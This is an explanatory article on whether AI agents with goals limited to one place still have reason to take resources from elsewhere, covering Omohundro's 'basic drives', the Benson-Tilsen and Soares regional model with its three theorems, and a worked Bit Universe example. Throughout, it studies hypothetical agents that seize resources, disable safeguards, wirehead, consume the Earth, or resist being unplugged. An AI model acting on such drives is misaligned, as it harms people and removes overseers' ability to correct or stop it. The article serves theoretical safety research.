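# Localized goals and the incentive to take resources from elsewhere

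## Goals limited to a place, a domain or a chain of causes

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to bring about. Some agents value a thing wherever it is. For example, a machine that maximizes paperclips values one on Mars as much as one on a desk. Other agents have a localized goal, meaning that everything they value for its own sake lies in some limited part of the world. The distinction matters for the safety of powerful AI systems because an agent that cares only about one small place would seem to have no reason for conflict with people who live elsewhere.

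The standard reason for doubting that a limited goal removes the incentive to take resources from elsewhere comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a paper on the "drives" of AI systems, Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone else's safety. Chess is a very self-contained interest, but playing it takes electricity and computing power, which have to come from outside the game. People often use "narrow goals" to mean several different things. To keep them separate, this section uses the example of an agent, called the caretaker, that cares only about a single building.

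### What the caretaker values and what it uses

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. The caretaker's final goal is that its building stays standing, dry and warm. Getting fuel is an instrumental goal, which the caretaker would drop if someone supplied the heat for free.

The caretaker doesn't need a built-in desire for fuel for this to happen. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares the case to air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, and this requires no inborn desire for tickets. The entry also warns against treating such habits as fixed rules. A strong chess program seems protective of its pawns, but it will give one away when doing so leads to checkmate.

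To say exactly what an agent values, theorists use a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. Write the state of the world as a pair $(b, o)$, where $b$ is the state of the building and $o$ the state of everything outside it. The caretaker's utility function then has the form

$$U(b, o) = u(b).$$

The building is the caretaker's target region, the part of the world whose state the final goal depends on. The caretaker is indifferent to the rest of the world, as *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines the term, meaning that its utility is the same whatever state the rest is in.

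Indifference in this sense is a property only of the utility function $U$. The caretaker chooses a policy $\pi$, a plan for how to act in each situation, that maximizes the expected value $E[u(b) \mid \pi]$. The state of the building next winter depends on that policy, but also on the gas main, the river, the neighbours' wiring and the city's planning office. So $o$ no longer appears in the utility function, but it still affects the probabilities used to calculate the expected value. The caretaker may therefore still have a reason to do something to us, even though it doesn't care about us.

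### Ways to narrow a goal

The caretaker's goal is limited in space. A designer could also limit it in time by counting only the building's condition up to 31 December. Eric Drexler describes goals with both kinds of limit as having "bounded scope and duration". This is different from a "bounded utility function", which in mathematics usually means a function whose output never exceeds some ceiling. Drexler's phrase is about the input, the region of space and time that the function depends on. The caretaker's $u$ could depend on only one building and still increase without limit, for example by one point for every further year that the walls stand.

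A goal can also be limited to a domain, which is a set of outcomes that share a subject but not necessarily a location. The usual example is chess, which can be played anywhere, so a goal about chess may be very narrow in subject and still have no spatial limits.

The most fine-grained way to limit a goal is causally, so that it depends only on certain variables or counts only effects that arrive by certain causal paths. A caretaker with such a goal might value a warm lobby only when the boiler has warmed it. It would then gain nothing from a heatwave or from persuading the tenants to shut the front door. A caretaker that valued only the number on the lobby thermometer would have a well-known defect, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described for the chess robot. A register inside the robot counts the games it has won. If the utility function is "make this register as big as possible",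 the robot can increment the register without playing chess. Researchers call this wireheading, after laboratory rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres and refused food. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal over what should happen in the world, which moves the target region from inside the machine to its surroundings.

### Small targets, large appetites

"It only cares about one building" is easy to hear as "it doesn't want much", or as "it can't do much". Neither follows.

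A goal is satiable if the agent can meet it fully, after which more of the valued thing adds nothing. "Get the lobby to 20 degrees by nine this morning" is roughly satiable. "Keep the building standing for as long as possible" is not, though both goals concern the same building. Arbital gives a more extreme example, a superintelligent agent whose only purpose is to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. The agent would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them. If one plan gives a 0.999 probability that the button stays down, another gives a slightly higher probability and uses up one more star. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every plan there is a better plan that uses one more joule, the agent has reason to use every joule it can reach. A goal about a few cubic centimetres can meet that condition, since an agent that is indifferent to the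 stars loses nothing it values by burning them. The entry makes an exception for agents that can be satisfied by bounded effort in a bounded region and whose utility function also penalizes side effects.

What the agent can do depends on its tools and its position. A caretaker that controls only one boiler valve cannot buy a gas field, whatever its utility function. If it also had a bank account and an internet connection, it could act across the world without any change in what it values. The agent's resource pool is what it holds at a given moment and can put to use anywhere. The extraction cost is what it must use up to obtain a further resource and bring it to where it is useful, and this tends to grow with distance. The outside would be completely irrelevant only if the building were causally isolated, so that nothing the agent did could affect the outside and nothing outside could affect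 the building, but no real building is isolated in this way.

In 2020 the researcher Adam Shimi proposed a measure of how local a goal is, based on how far from a system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. If $r$ is the radius of the smallest ball centred on the system that contains enough information to check this, the goal's locality is proportional to $1/r$. The idea was partly inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats. A basic thermostat has, at most, a goal about the state of its own sensor, so warming the sensor with a hand achieves the goal even in a freezing room. If the thermostat also has a camera, a position fix and the ability to infer the temperature from many inputs, then on Dennett's account its goal comes to be about the heat in the room, and the radius grows from centimetres to metres. Shimi expected wireheading to be the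 danger with very local goals and resource acquisition to be the danger with the least local ones.

One reader of the proposal pointed out that using the radius of a single ball around the agent mixes up the target's distance with its size. An agent that cares about a single vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as an agent that cares about the whole galaxy, because the ball has to stretch equally far for both. The reader suggested covering the relevant places with small balls, wherever those places are, and adding up the radii. The original score can also change when the goal does not. If a room is moved across the continent and its controller stays behind, the controller's goal "keep this room above 23 degrees" scores as less local.

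Only the repaired version fits "localized goal" as defined above. Running the caretaker from a server 3,000 kilometres away would leave its goal exactly as localized. But we can't infer from either number how much the agent will want from elsewhere. The button's ball is tiny, yet Arbital's agent uses stars to serve that goal. Even in wireheading, where $r$ is close to zero, the machine needs power and needs people not to interfere. Daniel Dewey, then of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that such an agent may keep acquiring energy and protecting itself from interference so that nobody can stop it from rewarding itself.

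### "Never look back"

The opposite intuition is that an agent with no interest in humans would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute it to Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, and his essay supports the attribution fairly well. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) wrote that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into. They "will leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley and has no wish to return.

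His case rests only partly on the room AIs would have to expand. He also expected AIs to come into existence with a non-violent scientific attitude, because without it they could not adapt to the extreme environments of space. Even so, he wrote that they would colonize the Moon and Mars, or perhaps take the planets apart. In this picture, the Earth is safe partly because the AIs have good character and partly because he assumes they won't bother with it when so much else is available.

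Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute that assumption. An agent with plenty of resources elsewhere may still take those here, because it can have both. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one has to argue that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, and cite estimates that a square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, another $10^8$ joules in energy-rich biomass. The biomass is worth about ten days of sun, so most of the long-run value is in the land. Similarly, a caretaker with a cheap gas contract still has reason to take the firewood in the yard next door if it is worth more than the effort of carrying it over.

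It is a good reply to Tipler's argument from space, but it assumes that the agent can still use one more joule and has nothing better to do with the effort of collecting it. For example, a caretaker with a full woodshed and a goal that can be fully met might well leave the firewood where it is.

Besides Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention two sceptics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, but neither makes Tipler's argument. Without appealing to abundance, Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that intelligence is skill at finding means, that goals come from elsewhere, and that the urge to dominate is a product of primate evolution which a machine need not share. He asks why a system would want to disable its safeguards.

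According to the instrumental argument, a system with no urge to dominate would still disable a safeguard because it stood between the system and its goal. Pinker anticipates this argument when he considers a machine so good at commandeering energy that it tramples on human safety. He replies that AI progress is slow enough for engineers to add fail-safe precautions as they go. That is a forecast about engineering, and it does not address what an indifferent agent has reason to do.

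Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, comes closer to describing indifference, saying that thinking machines are neither for us nor against us. But he concedes that machines could become self-interested if they had to compete for resources such as electricity to survive and could alter their own behaviour. Pagel thinks people would have to create these conditions, whereas on Omohundro's view almost any goal creates them, because a machine without electricity can't achieve anything.

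### The chess robot and the Riemann hypothesis

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting both. It could do so by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Its utility function doesn't penalize theft, or murdering a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, simplifies the argument for self-protection so that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it. A robot whose goal is to play chess should stay on because it can't play while it's off.

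*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the European-funded research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects all of this. It argues that a chess program searches a space its designers defined, the game of chess, and that the program's goal has meaning only relative to that space. It concludes that such a program could not, by definition, begin to consider bank robbery, however much computing power it had.

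This is right about chess engines, since an engine that only ranks legal moves will never output "rob a bank". But it isn't true "by definition". The definition of winning at chess limits which outcomes count as success, not which actions an agent can take. An engine stays at the board because someone gave it only moves to choose from. Responsible Intelligent Systems in effect grants this point when it says that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants is taught chess and then kills its opponent. Omohundro was talking about systems that pursue a goal by taking actions in the world, so the two sides disagree more about which kind of machine people will build than about chess.

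The chess robot has a different weakness as a test of localized goals. Its goal of playing "as many games as possible" is unlimited, and the games could take place anywhere, so a critic can argue that the robot takes resources because its goal is so large. An example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is less open to this objection. An AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and decides to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that can search through proofs more efficiently. However, the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* entry says only that the idea "possibly" goes back to Minsky in slightly different words, and in its version the AI converts all the matter in the solar system.

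This AI's goal is to find a single proof, which might take up little space, and it is done once it has the proof. It seeks more resources because nobody knows in advance how much computation the search will take. So an agent with a small, finite goal can still need a lot of resources from elsewhere while it is working towards that goal.

Both examples depend on computing power, which makes the argument easier because a computer can run on electricity from anywhere. A goal limited to a building is a harder case. Much of what the world contains is useless for the building, and some threats to it, such as a flood or a demolition order, are not resources. How, then, does the outside world come to matter to an agent that is indifferent to it?

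## The regional model and its three theorems

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regional model, nothing the agent does in one region directly changes another. But the agent draws on a single stock of resources wherever it acts, and every result in the paper depends on this shared stock. For example, firewood from the yard next door can heat the caretaker's building.

According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote the paper with contributions from Nate Soares. Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Soares was MIRI's executive director. They credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. In its newsletter of 3 December, MIRI (2015) reported that a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference had accepted the paper. The workshop met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, according to *AAAI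 Workshop* (2016), a page in the computer science bibliography dblp.

The philosopher Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that most other theorems about power-seeking build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who asked what most possible reward functions would favour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead start from one agent with one utility function and ask what it does in a region it doesn't care about, which is the question a localized goal raises.

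### Regions, states and actions

The universe consists of $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$ from a set $S_i$ of possible states, and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for every region at once, from a set $A_i$. Each region has its own transition function, a rule that takes the current state and the action and gives the next state:

$$s_i^{t+1} = T_i(a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

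This rule doesn't depend on any other region's state or action. It is also deterministic, so the agent can predict the exact outcome of any plan. All the sets are finite, and every region has a HALT action that is always available.

Suppose there are two regions, the caretaker's building and the neighbour's yard. The building's state is the number of warm nights so far, from 0 to 3. The yard's state is "stacked" if it contains a log and "bare" if it doesn't. The caretaker can burn a log in the building, which adds one to the number of warm nights, and it can fetch the log in the yard.

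### The resource pool

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all resources that could exist. At step $t$ the agent holds a pool $R^t \subseteq \mathcal{R}$ and gives region $i$ a share $R_i^t$ of it. A resource can go to only one region at a time, and the agent can leave some of the pool unallocated. A region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. For example, burning requires a log, while HALT requires nothing.

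A second function, $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i)$, gives the set of resources that come back from region $i$ after the action. The new pool is whatever the agent left unallocated, together with whatever comes back from each region:

$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

Say the caretaker starts with two logs, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and a wheelbarrow $w$. Burning a log returns nothing. Fetching needs the wheelbarrow, and returns it along with the neighbour's log $\ell_3$. If the caretaker fetches on the first night and burns a log every night, the pool changes like this:

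| Step | Pool | In the building | In the yard | Warm nights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\ell_1, \ell_2, w$ | burn $\ell_1$ | fetch, using $w$ | 1 |
| 1 | $\ell_2, \ell_3, w$ | burn $\ell_2$ | HALT | 2 |
| 2 | $\ell_3, w$ | burn $\ell_3$ | HALT | 3 |
| 3 | $w$ | HALT | HALT | 3 |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resource" broadly, counting a technology as a resource that lets the agent turn some resources into others. To represent space travel, they give the agent only ineffective actions in a distant region until it has obtained and used the resources the journey requires. The resources used up in extraction have no separate symbol but are included in $T_i^R$, as the difference between what the agent sends into a region and what comes back.

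A larger pool of resources also never takes away an option, because the agent can always leave an unwanted log unallocated without penalty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on this when they say that resources are never detrimental.

### Strategies and utility

A strategy specifies every region's action and the allocation of resources at each step, ending with HALT in every region. It is feasible if every share comes out of the pool, each region's share permits its action, and the states and resources follow the rules above. A partial strategy covers only some of the regions. To study part of the universe on its own, Benson-Tilsen and Soares also ask which partial strategies would be feasible if additional resources were added to the pool at each step.

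The agent has a utility function $U_i$ for each region, and its total utility is the sum:

$$U(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The value of a strategy is the utility of the final state alone. The example uses a tally to keep a record of the winter in the building's state, because otherwise a building that was freezing all winter but warm on the last night would get the highest utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says that the power-seeking theorems, as a group, assume the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards over time. That description doesn't fit this paper, which counts only the final state and uses no discounting.

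The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest value. If several strategies tie, Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which one it picks.

### Null actions and cheap lunches

The theorems use six terms. In the table, $P^t$ stands for the resources that a plan in region $i$ uses at step $t$, and $R^t$ and $R_j^t$ are the pool and the shares under some strategy for the whole universe.

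| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to region $i$ | $U_i(s) = U_i(s')$ for all $s, s' \in S_i$ | The region's state makes no difference to utility |
| Null action | $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \subseteq R_i$ | Nothing new comes back |
| Resource-preserving action | $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \supseteq R_i$ | Everything the agent put in comes back |
| Cheap lunch | A partial strategy in region $i$, feasible given $P^t$, with every action resource-preserving and at least one not null | The plan never loses a resource and at some point gains one |
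| Free lunch | A cheap lunch with $P^t = \varnothing$ for all $t$ | The plan gains a resource and needs none to begin with |
| Compatibility with a strategy | $P^t \subseteq R^t \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t$ for all $t$ | The plan uses only what the strategy doesn't need in other regions |

Fetching the log is a cheap lunch because the caretaker gets the wheelbarrow back along with the log. It would be a free lunch if the caretaker could carry the log by hand. Fetching the log with the wheelbarrow is compatible with any strategy that leaves the wheelbarrow idle that night.

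Whether an action is null depends on resources, so a null action can still be harmful. Setting fire to the neighbour's woodpile is null because it yields no resources. Buying the log is non-null because the caretaker gives up a coin and gets something new. The theorems conclude only that the agent takes a non-null action in a region, which doesn't necessarily mean that it does harm there.

The formal definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than the paper's example suggests. In the example, building solar panels takes a lot of energy and returns it later. But the definition requires every action to return what it used by the next time step. A panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to build it qualifies only if a time step lasts at least a year.

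### Theorem 1: when the agent may take the resources

Most of the work is in a lemma.

**Lemma 1.** *Let $b$ be a feasible strategy that takes only null actions in region $i$, and let $a$ be a cheap lunch in region $i$ that is compatible with $b$. Let $c$ be the strategy that follows $b$ everywhere else and $a$ in region $i$. Then $c$ is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region $i$, $U(c) = U(b)$.*

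To prove it, we compare the pools step by step. Let $R^t$ be the pool under $b$ and $Q^t$ the pool under $c$. They are equal at the start. Suppose that at step $t$ the pool $Q^t$ contains everything in $R^t$. Then the agent can give every other region the same share as under $b$, and by compatibility it still has $P^t$ to spare for the lunch. The next pool is

$$Q^{t+1} = \Big(Q^t \setminus \big(P^t \cup \bigcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t\big)\Big) \cup T_i^R(P^t, a^t, s_i^t) \cup \bigcup_{j \neq i} T_j^R(R_j^t, b_j^t, s_j^t).$$

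The lunch returns all of $P^t$, so taking $P^t$ out of the pool leaves no gap afterwards. Hence

$$Q^{t+1} \supseteq \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_{j \neq i} T_j^R(R_j^t, b_j^t, s_j^t) \supseteq R^{t+1}.$$

The last inclusion holds because $b$ took only null actions in region $i$, so any resources that came back from that region were already in the share $R_i^t$, which the first bracket still includes. So $Q^t$ contains $R^t$ at every step, and the agent always has the resources $b$ needs in the other regions.

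The actions outside region $i$ are the same under both strategies. Each region's state depends only on the actions taken there, so the final states outside region $i$ are also the same. Region $i$ may end up in a different state, but an indifferent agent gets the same utility from it either way. Therefore $U(c) = U(b)$.

**Theorem 1.** *Suppose there is an optimal strategy and a cheap lunch in region $i$ that is compatible with it. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.*

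If the optimal strategy already includes such an action, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, adding the cheap lunch gives a new strategy that has the same utility by Lemma 1, so it is also optimal.

A corollary covers free lunches, which use no resources and so are compatible with every strategy. The conclusion therefore holds for them whatever the agent values elsewhere. For other cheap lunches, the utility function still matters indirectly, because it determines which strategies are optimal and so which resources they leave unused.

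The important word in Theorem 1 is "some". Consider a caretaker whose utility is the number of warm nights it gets, up to a maximum of 2. It can burn its own two logs and leave the yard alone, or it can burn them and also take the neighbour's log and leave it unused in the shed. Both strategies give a utility of 2 and are optimal, so the theorem implies only that the caretaker *might* take the log. Its choice could depend on anything from a bug to a preference for shorter plans.

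Benson-Tilsen and Soares present the result as showing how hard it is to rule out such actions, since doing so would require at least checking that no plan in the region is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy. In the informal argument before the theorems, they make the stronger claim that an agent will take any action that enlarges its pool unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Theorem 1 doesn't establish this, because the two-night caretaker has no reason to avoid the yard but also no reason to go there.

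### Theorem 2: when the agent must take them

To conclude that the agent must take the extra resources, and not just that it may, we need them to be useful to it. Theorem 2 compares what the agent can achieve with and without them.

Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from all regions other than $i$ with no additional resources:

$$u = \max \{\, U(a) : a \text{ is a partial strategy outside } i, \text{ feasible with no additional resources} \,\}.$$

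"No additional resources" means the agent goes without only what it could have got from region $i$. It still has its starting pool and everything it can get from the other regions.

**Theorem 2.** *Let $b$ be a partial strategy for the regions outside $i$ that is feasible given extra resources $E^t$, and let $c$ be a cheap lunch in region $i$ that uses resources $P^t$. Suppose that:*

1. *$c$ is compatible with $b$;*
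2. *the gains from $c$ supply the extra resources, so that $E^{t+1} \subseteq T_i^R(P^t, c^t, s_i^t) \setminus P^t$ at every step;*
3. *$U(b) > u$.*

*If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.*

At the first step $b$ has to manage without extras, since the lunch hasn't produced anything yet.

To prove this, let $d$ be the strategy that follows $b$ outside region $i$ and $c$ inside it. This strategy is feasible because the lunch uses only resources that $b$ leaves idle and supplies the extra resources that $b$ uses. Let $u_i$ be the constant utility the agent gets from region $i$. Then $U(d) = U(b) + u_i$.

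Now take any strategy $e$ that has only null actions in region $i$. Nothing new ever comes back from that region under $e$, so the agent could carry out the rest of $e$ without it, simply by leaving in the pool whatever $e$ would have sent there. The part of $e$ outside region $i$ is therefore feasible with no additional resources and is worth at most $u$. Putting these together,

$$U(d) = U(b) + u_i > u + u_i \geq U(e).$$

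Since $d$ beats $e$, $e$ is not optimal. The same is true of every strategy with only null actions in region $i$, so every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

Because the inequality $U(b) > u$ is strict, the conclusion holds for every optimal strategy, not just some optimal strategy. Compatibility and the supply of extras only ensure that the agent can carry out $d$. If $U(b)$ were equal to $u$, the proof would give $U(d) \geq U(e)$, and a strategy that left the region alone could still be optimal.

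For a caretaker that values all three warm nights, $u$ is 2, because it has two logs of its own. With the neighbour's log it gets 3. Every strategy that leaves the yard alone is therefore worse than fetching the log, so an optimal caretaker must fetch it. This caretaker differs from the two-night caretaker only in that a third log improves its result. The yard, the wheelbarrow and the indifference are the same.

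The abundant resources that Tipler appealed to count towards $u$, because the asteroid belt is outside the human region. They protect the Earth only if they make $u$ as high as the agent could get by also using the Earth's resources.

In its announcement, MIRI said the result showed that highly capable agents "nearly always" try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to be worth extracting. That qualification is a fair paraphrase of the theorem's conditions, but "nearly always" is not part of any theorem in the paper, which doesn't measure how often the conditions hold.

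Theorem 2 also falls short of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that rational agents will tend to seize *all* available resources. It guarantees at least one non-null action, which might be fetching a single log. Showing that the agent takes a second action requires checking that it would improve the result too, and so on for each one after that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a separate argument that the agent in their toy example, the Bit Universe, uses up nearly everything.

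### Theorem 3: when the agent cares a little

So far the agent has had no interest at all in region $i$. Theorem 3 allows it some. Let

$$\Delta u_i = \max_{s, s' \in S_i} |U_i(s) - U_i(s')|$$

be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region, which is the most the agent could ever gain or lose there.

**Theorem 3.** *Suppose that compatibility and the supply of extras hold as in Theorem 2, and that $U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.*

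The proof assumes the worst about taking the resources and the best about not taking them. At worst, $d$ leaves region $i$ in its least valuable state. At best, a strategy $e$ with only null actions there leaves it in its most valuable state. Even so,

$$U(d) \geq U(b) + \min_s U_i(s) > u + \Delta u_i + \min_s U_i(s) = u + \max_s U_i(s) \geq U(e).$$

When $\Delta u_i = 0$ the agent is indifferent, and the result is the same as Theorem 2.

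Suppose the three-night caretaker likes the look of the stacked yard, getting a utility of $\delta$ from it and none from a bare one. The log is worth one warm night, so if $\delta$ is less than 1, every optimal strategy still takes it. For the two-night caretaker, any positive $\delta$ makes every optimal strategy leave the log, because taking it loses $\delta$ and gains nothing. A very slight concern for the outside can therefore stop an agent that merely *may* take resources, but stopping one that *must* take them requires a concern at least as large as the gain.

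However, the threshold is cautious, and a region whose $\Delta u_i$ exceeds it is not always protected. Suppose the yard also has roses that are worth 5 to the caretaker. Then $\Delta u_i$ is at least 5, much more than the value of the one warm night that the log provides, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply. But if the caretaker cares about the roses and not about the woodpile, it will still fetch the log, because doing so doesn't harm the roses. The log is protected only if the caretaker cares about it, and $\Delta u_i$ measures how much the caretaker cares about everything in the yard.

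Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Theorem 3 a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. If some actions in the real world yield more resources than they use, and those resources let agents do more, then most agents will have a strong incentive to take those actions. Both conditions are claims about the world that the proof assumes.

### An easy proof and a slip in restating it

The paper says that its theorems "are not mathematically difficult" and that they will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Its aim was to formally define a convergent instrumental goal, one useful for many different final goals. Theorem 2 reduces to a simple argument. If some strategy that takes resources from a region is better than the best strategy that takes none, then every optimal strategy takes some. This argument doesn't mention cheap lunches, so it also covers the solar panel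 that takes years to return the energy used to make it. Finding a cheap lunch is a way to show that a better strategy exists without working out the whole plan from scratch.

The comparison is still easy to get wrong. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), a critique of the paper, restates the model with utility summed over every time step instead of taken from the final state. Its version of Theorem 2 also differs from the original in two other ways.

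One difference is that Thorstad compares against strategies that begin with no resources, while the original compares against strategies with no *additional* resources. Under Thorstad's baseline, a caretaker with a hundred logs in the shed would be compared with a caretaker whose shed is empty. Doing better in that comparison wouldn't show that the first caretaker needed anything from the yard.

The other is more serious. In Thorstad's version, the theorem applies if the agent raises its utility by adding a cheap lunch to its best strategy while keeping its actions everywhere else the same. An indifferent agent can never meet this condition, because Lemma 1 proves that the two strategies have equal utility, and summing over time doesn't change that. In the original, $b$ is a *new* strategy for the other regions, one the agent previously lacked the resources to carry out. Fetching the neighbour's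 log gives the three-night caretaker a third warm night only if it changes what it does at home and burns that log as well as the two it already had.

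## A worked example: the Bit Universe

Theorem 2 doesn't settle how much an agent will take from a region it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares study this question in the Bit Universe, a model where energy is the only resource. The model is simple enough to solve by hand in small cases, including ones where the agent does care about the region.

### The rules

Every region contains $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The values 0 and 1 stand for two ordered arrangements of matter and X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can do either or both of the following in each region:

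- Burn one bit. A 0 or a 1 becomes an X permanently, and the agent gains one unit of energy.
- Flip one bit. This costs one unit of energy and turns a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0.

The agent wants 1s, and gives each region $i$ a weight $w_i \geq 0$:

$$U = \sum_i w_i \times (\text{number of 1s in region } i).$$

A 0 therefore has no value to the agent if left in place, but burning it yields as much energy as burning a 1. In the regional model's terms, burning is a free lunch and flipping is a null action.

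### The indifferent case

Let $h$ be a region with weight 0, and let every other region have a positive weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the other regions together start with at least $m$ 0s, every optimal strategy burns all of the bits in $h$, or all but one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal strategy leaves two bits of $h$ unburned, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If there is still a 0 somewhere outside $h$, the agent could burn $x_1$ and use the energy to flip that 0 to a 1. That raises its utility, so the strategy wasn't optimal.

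If there are no 0s left outside $h$, the agent has flipped or burned every original 0 there. Flipping them all would take at least $m$ units of energy, and $h$ has supplied at most $m - 2$, so the agent must have burned some bit $y$ outside $h$. It could have burned $x_1$ instead and kept $y$. If $y$ was a 1, the agent would then have an extra 1. If $y$ was a 0, the agent could also have burned $x_2$ and used the energy to flip $y$, with the same result. So again the strategy wasn't optimal.

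The counting step assumes that the agent starts with fewer than two units of energy, an assumption Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't state. If there were exactly $m$ 0s outside $h$ and the agent started with $m$ units, it could flip them all and would have no use for $h$.

The "all but one" is also necessary. Suppose each region has a single bit, and the two regions outside $h$ are equally weighted and each contain a 0. The agent can burn the bit in $h$ to flip one of the 0s, or burn one of the 0s to flip the other. Both strategies end with a single 1, so an optimal agent might leave $h$ alone.

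### Two regions and three outcomes

The following example is not in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper. Region $a$ has weight 1 and contains 0000. Region $h$ has weight $w$ and contains 0101. The agent starts with no energy and can take any number of steps.

Without $h$, the best the agent can do is burn two of the bits in $a$ and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. Getting three 1s would take three units of energy, but only one bit would be left to burn.

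Now suppose the agent can use $h$, with $w = 0$. It burns all four bits there and flips all four bits in $a$, which gives a utility of 4. The four units from $h$ add only two 1s because, for each additional 1 in $a$, the agent uses one unit to flip the bit and forgoes the unit it would have gained by burning it.

If $w$ is positive, the 1s in $h$ count too. The main options are:

| Final state of $h$ | What the agent does | 1s in $a$ | Utility |
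|---|---|---|---|
| XXXX | Burns all of $h$, flips all of $a$ | 4 | $4$ |
| X1X1 | Burns the 0s in $h$ and one bit in $a$, flips the rest of $a$ | 3 | $3 + 2w$ |
| 1111 | Burns three bits in $a$, flips the fourth and both 0s in $h$ | 1 | $1 + 4w$ |
| 0101 | Leaves $h$ alone | 2 | $2 + 2w$ |

If the agent finished with one 1 in $h$, it could get at most three in $a$, which is worse than X1X1. With three 1s in $h$, it could get two in $a$, for a utility of $2 + 3w$. This is halfway between the utilities for X1X1 and 1111, so it is never higher than both.

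Comparing the utilities gives three regimes:

- For $w < 1/2$, the agent strips $h$ completely.
- For $1/2 < w < 1$, it burns the 0s in $h$ and keeps the 1s.
- For $w > 1$, it sets every bit in $h$ to 1.

The first boundary is at 1/2 because burning the two 1s in $h$ loses $2w$ and provides the energy for one more 1 in $a$. The second is at 1 because turning a 0 into a 1 takes two units of energy in either region, so the agent does it in whichever region has the higher weight.

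Leaving $h$ alone is never optimal. Whatever $w$ is, it gives exactly one less than burning the two 0s and keeping the 1s.

This depends on the agent being able to burn 0s. In Thorstad's retelling of the Bit Universe, only 1s yield energy, and utility adds up over time. Under those rules, an agent with $w > 1$ would leave 0101 unchanged. Burning a 1 in $h$ would provide enough energy to create at most one 1 elsewhere, which would be worth no more and would arrive a step later. In the original, an agent that cares about $h$ still disturbs it because $h$ contains fuel that the agent doesn't value.

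### How the example compares with Theorem 3

Theorem 3 guarantees a non-null action in a region when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose there. In this example, the agent can get 4 from $a$ with the energy from $h$ and 2 without it. The best and worst states of $h$ differ by $4w$. The theorem therefore applies when

$$4 > 2 + 4w, \quad \text{that is, when } w < 1/2.$$

But the agent keeps burning the 0s in $h$ until $w$ reaches 1. This leaves the 1s intact, just as taking the neighbour's log left the roses intact. The condition in Theorem 3 is sufficient for extraction but not necessary.

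Complete stripping also stops being optimal at 1/2 by coincidence. If $h$ had started as 0001, the theorem would give the same bound, but stripping the region would be optimal up to $w = 1$.

When $w > 1$, the agent takes no energy from $h$. It burns most of $a$ and uses the energy on $h$. Half of the bits in $h$ still change, but a theorem about non-null actions doesn't cover this because flipping a bit is a null action.

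### Valuing a region and leaving it alone

Thorstad objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect the human region to have a low weight. Designers choose the weights and could easily make that one large. The agent would then move resources *into* the human region, which Thorstad says is not obviously bad.

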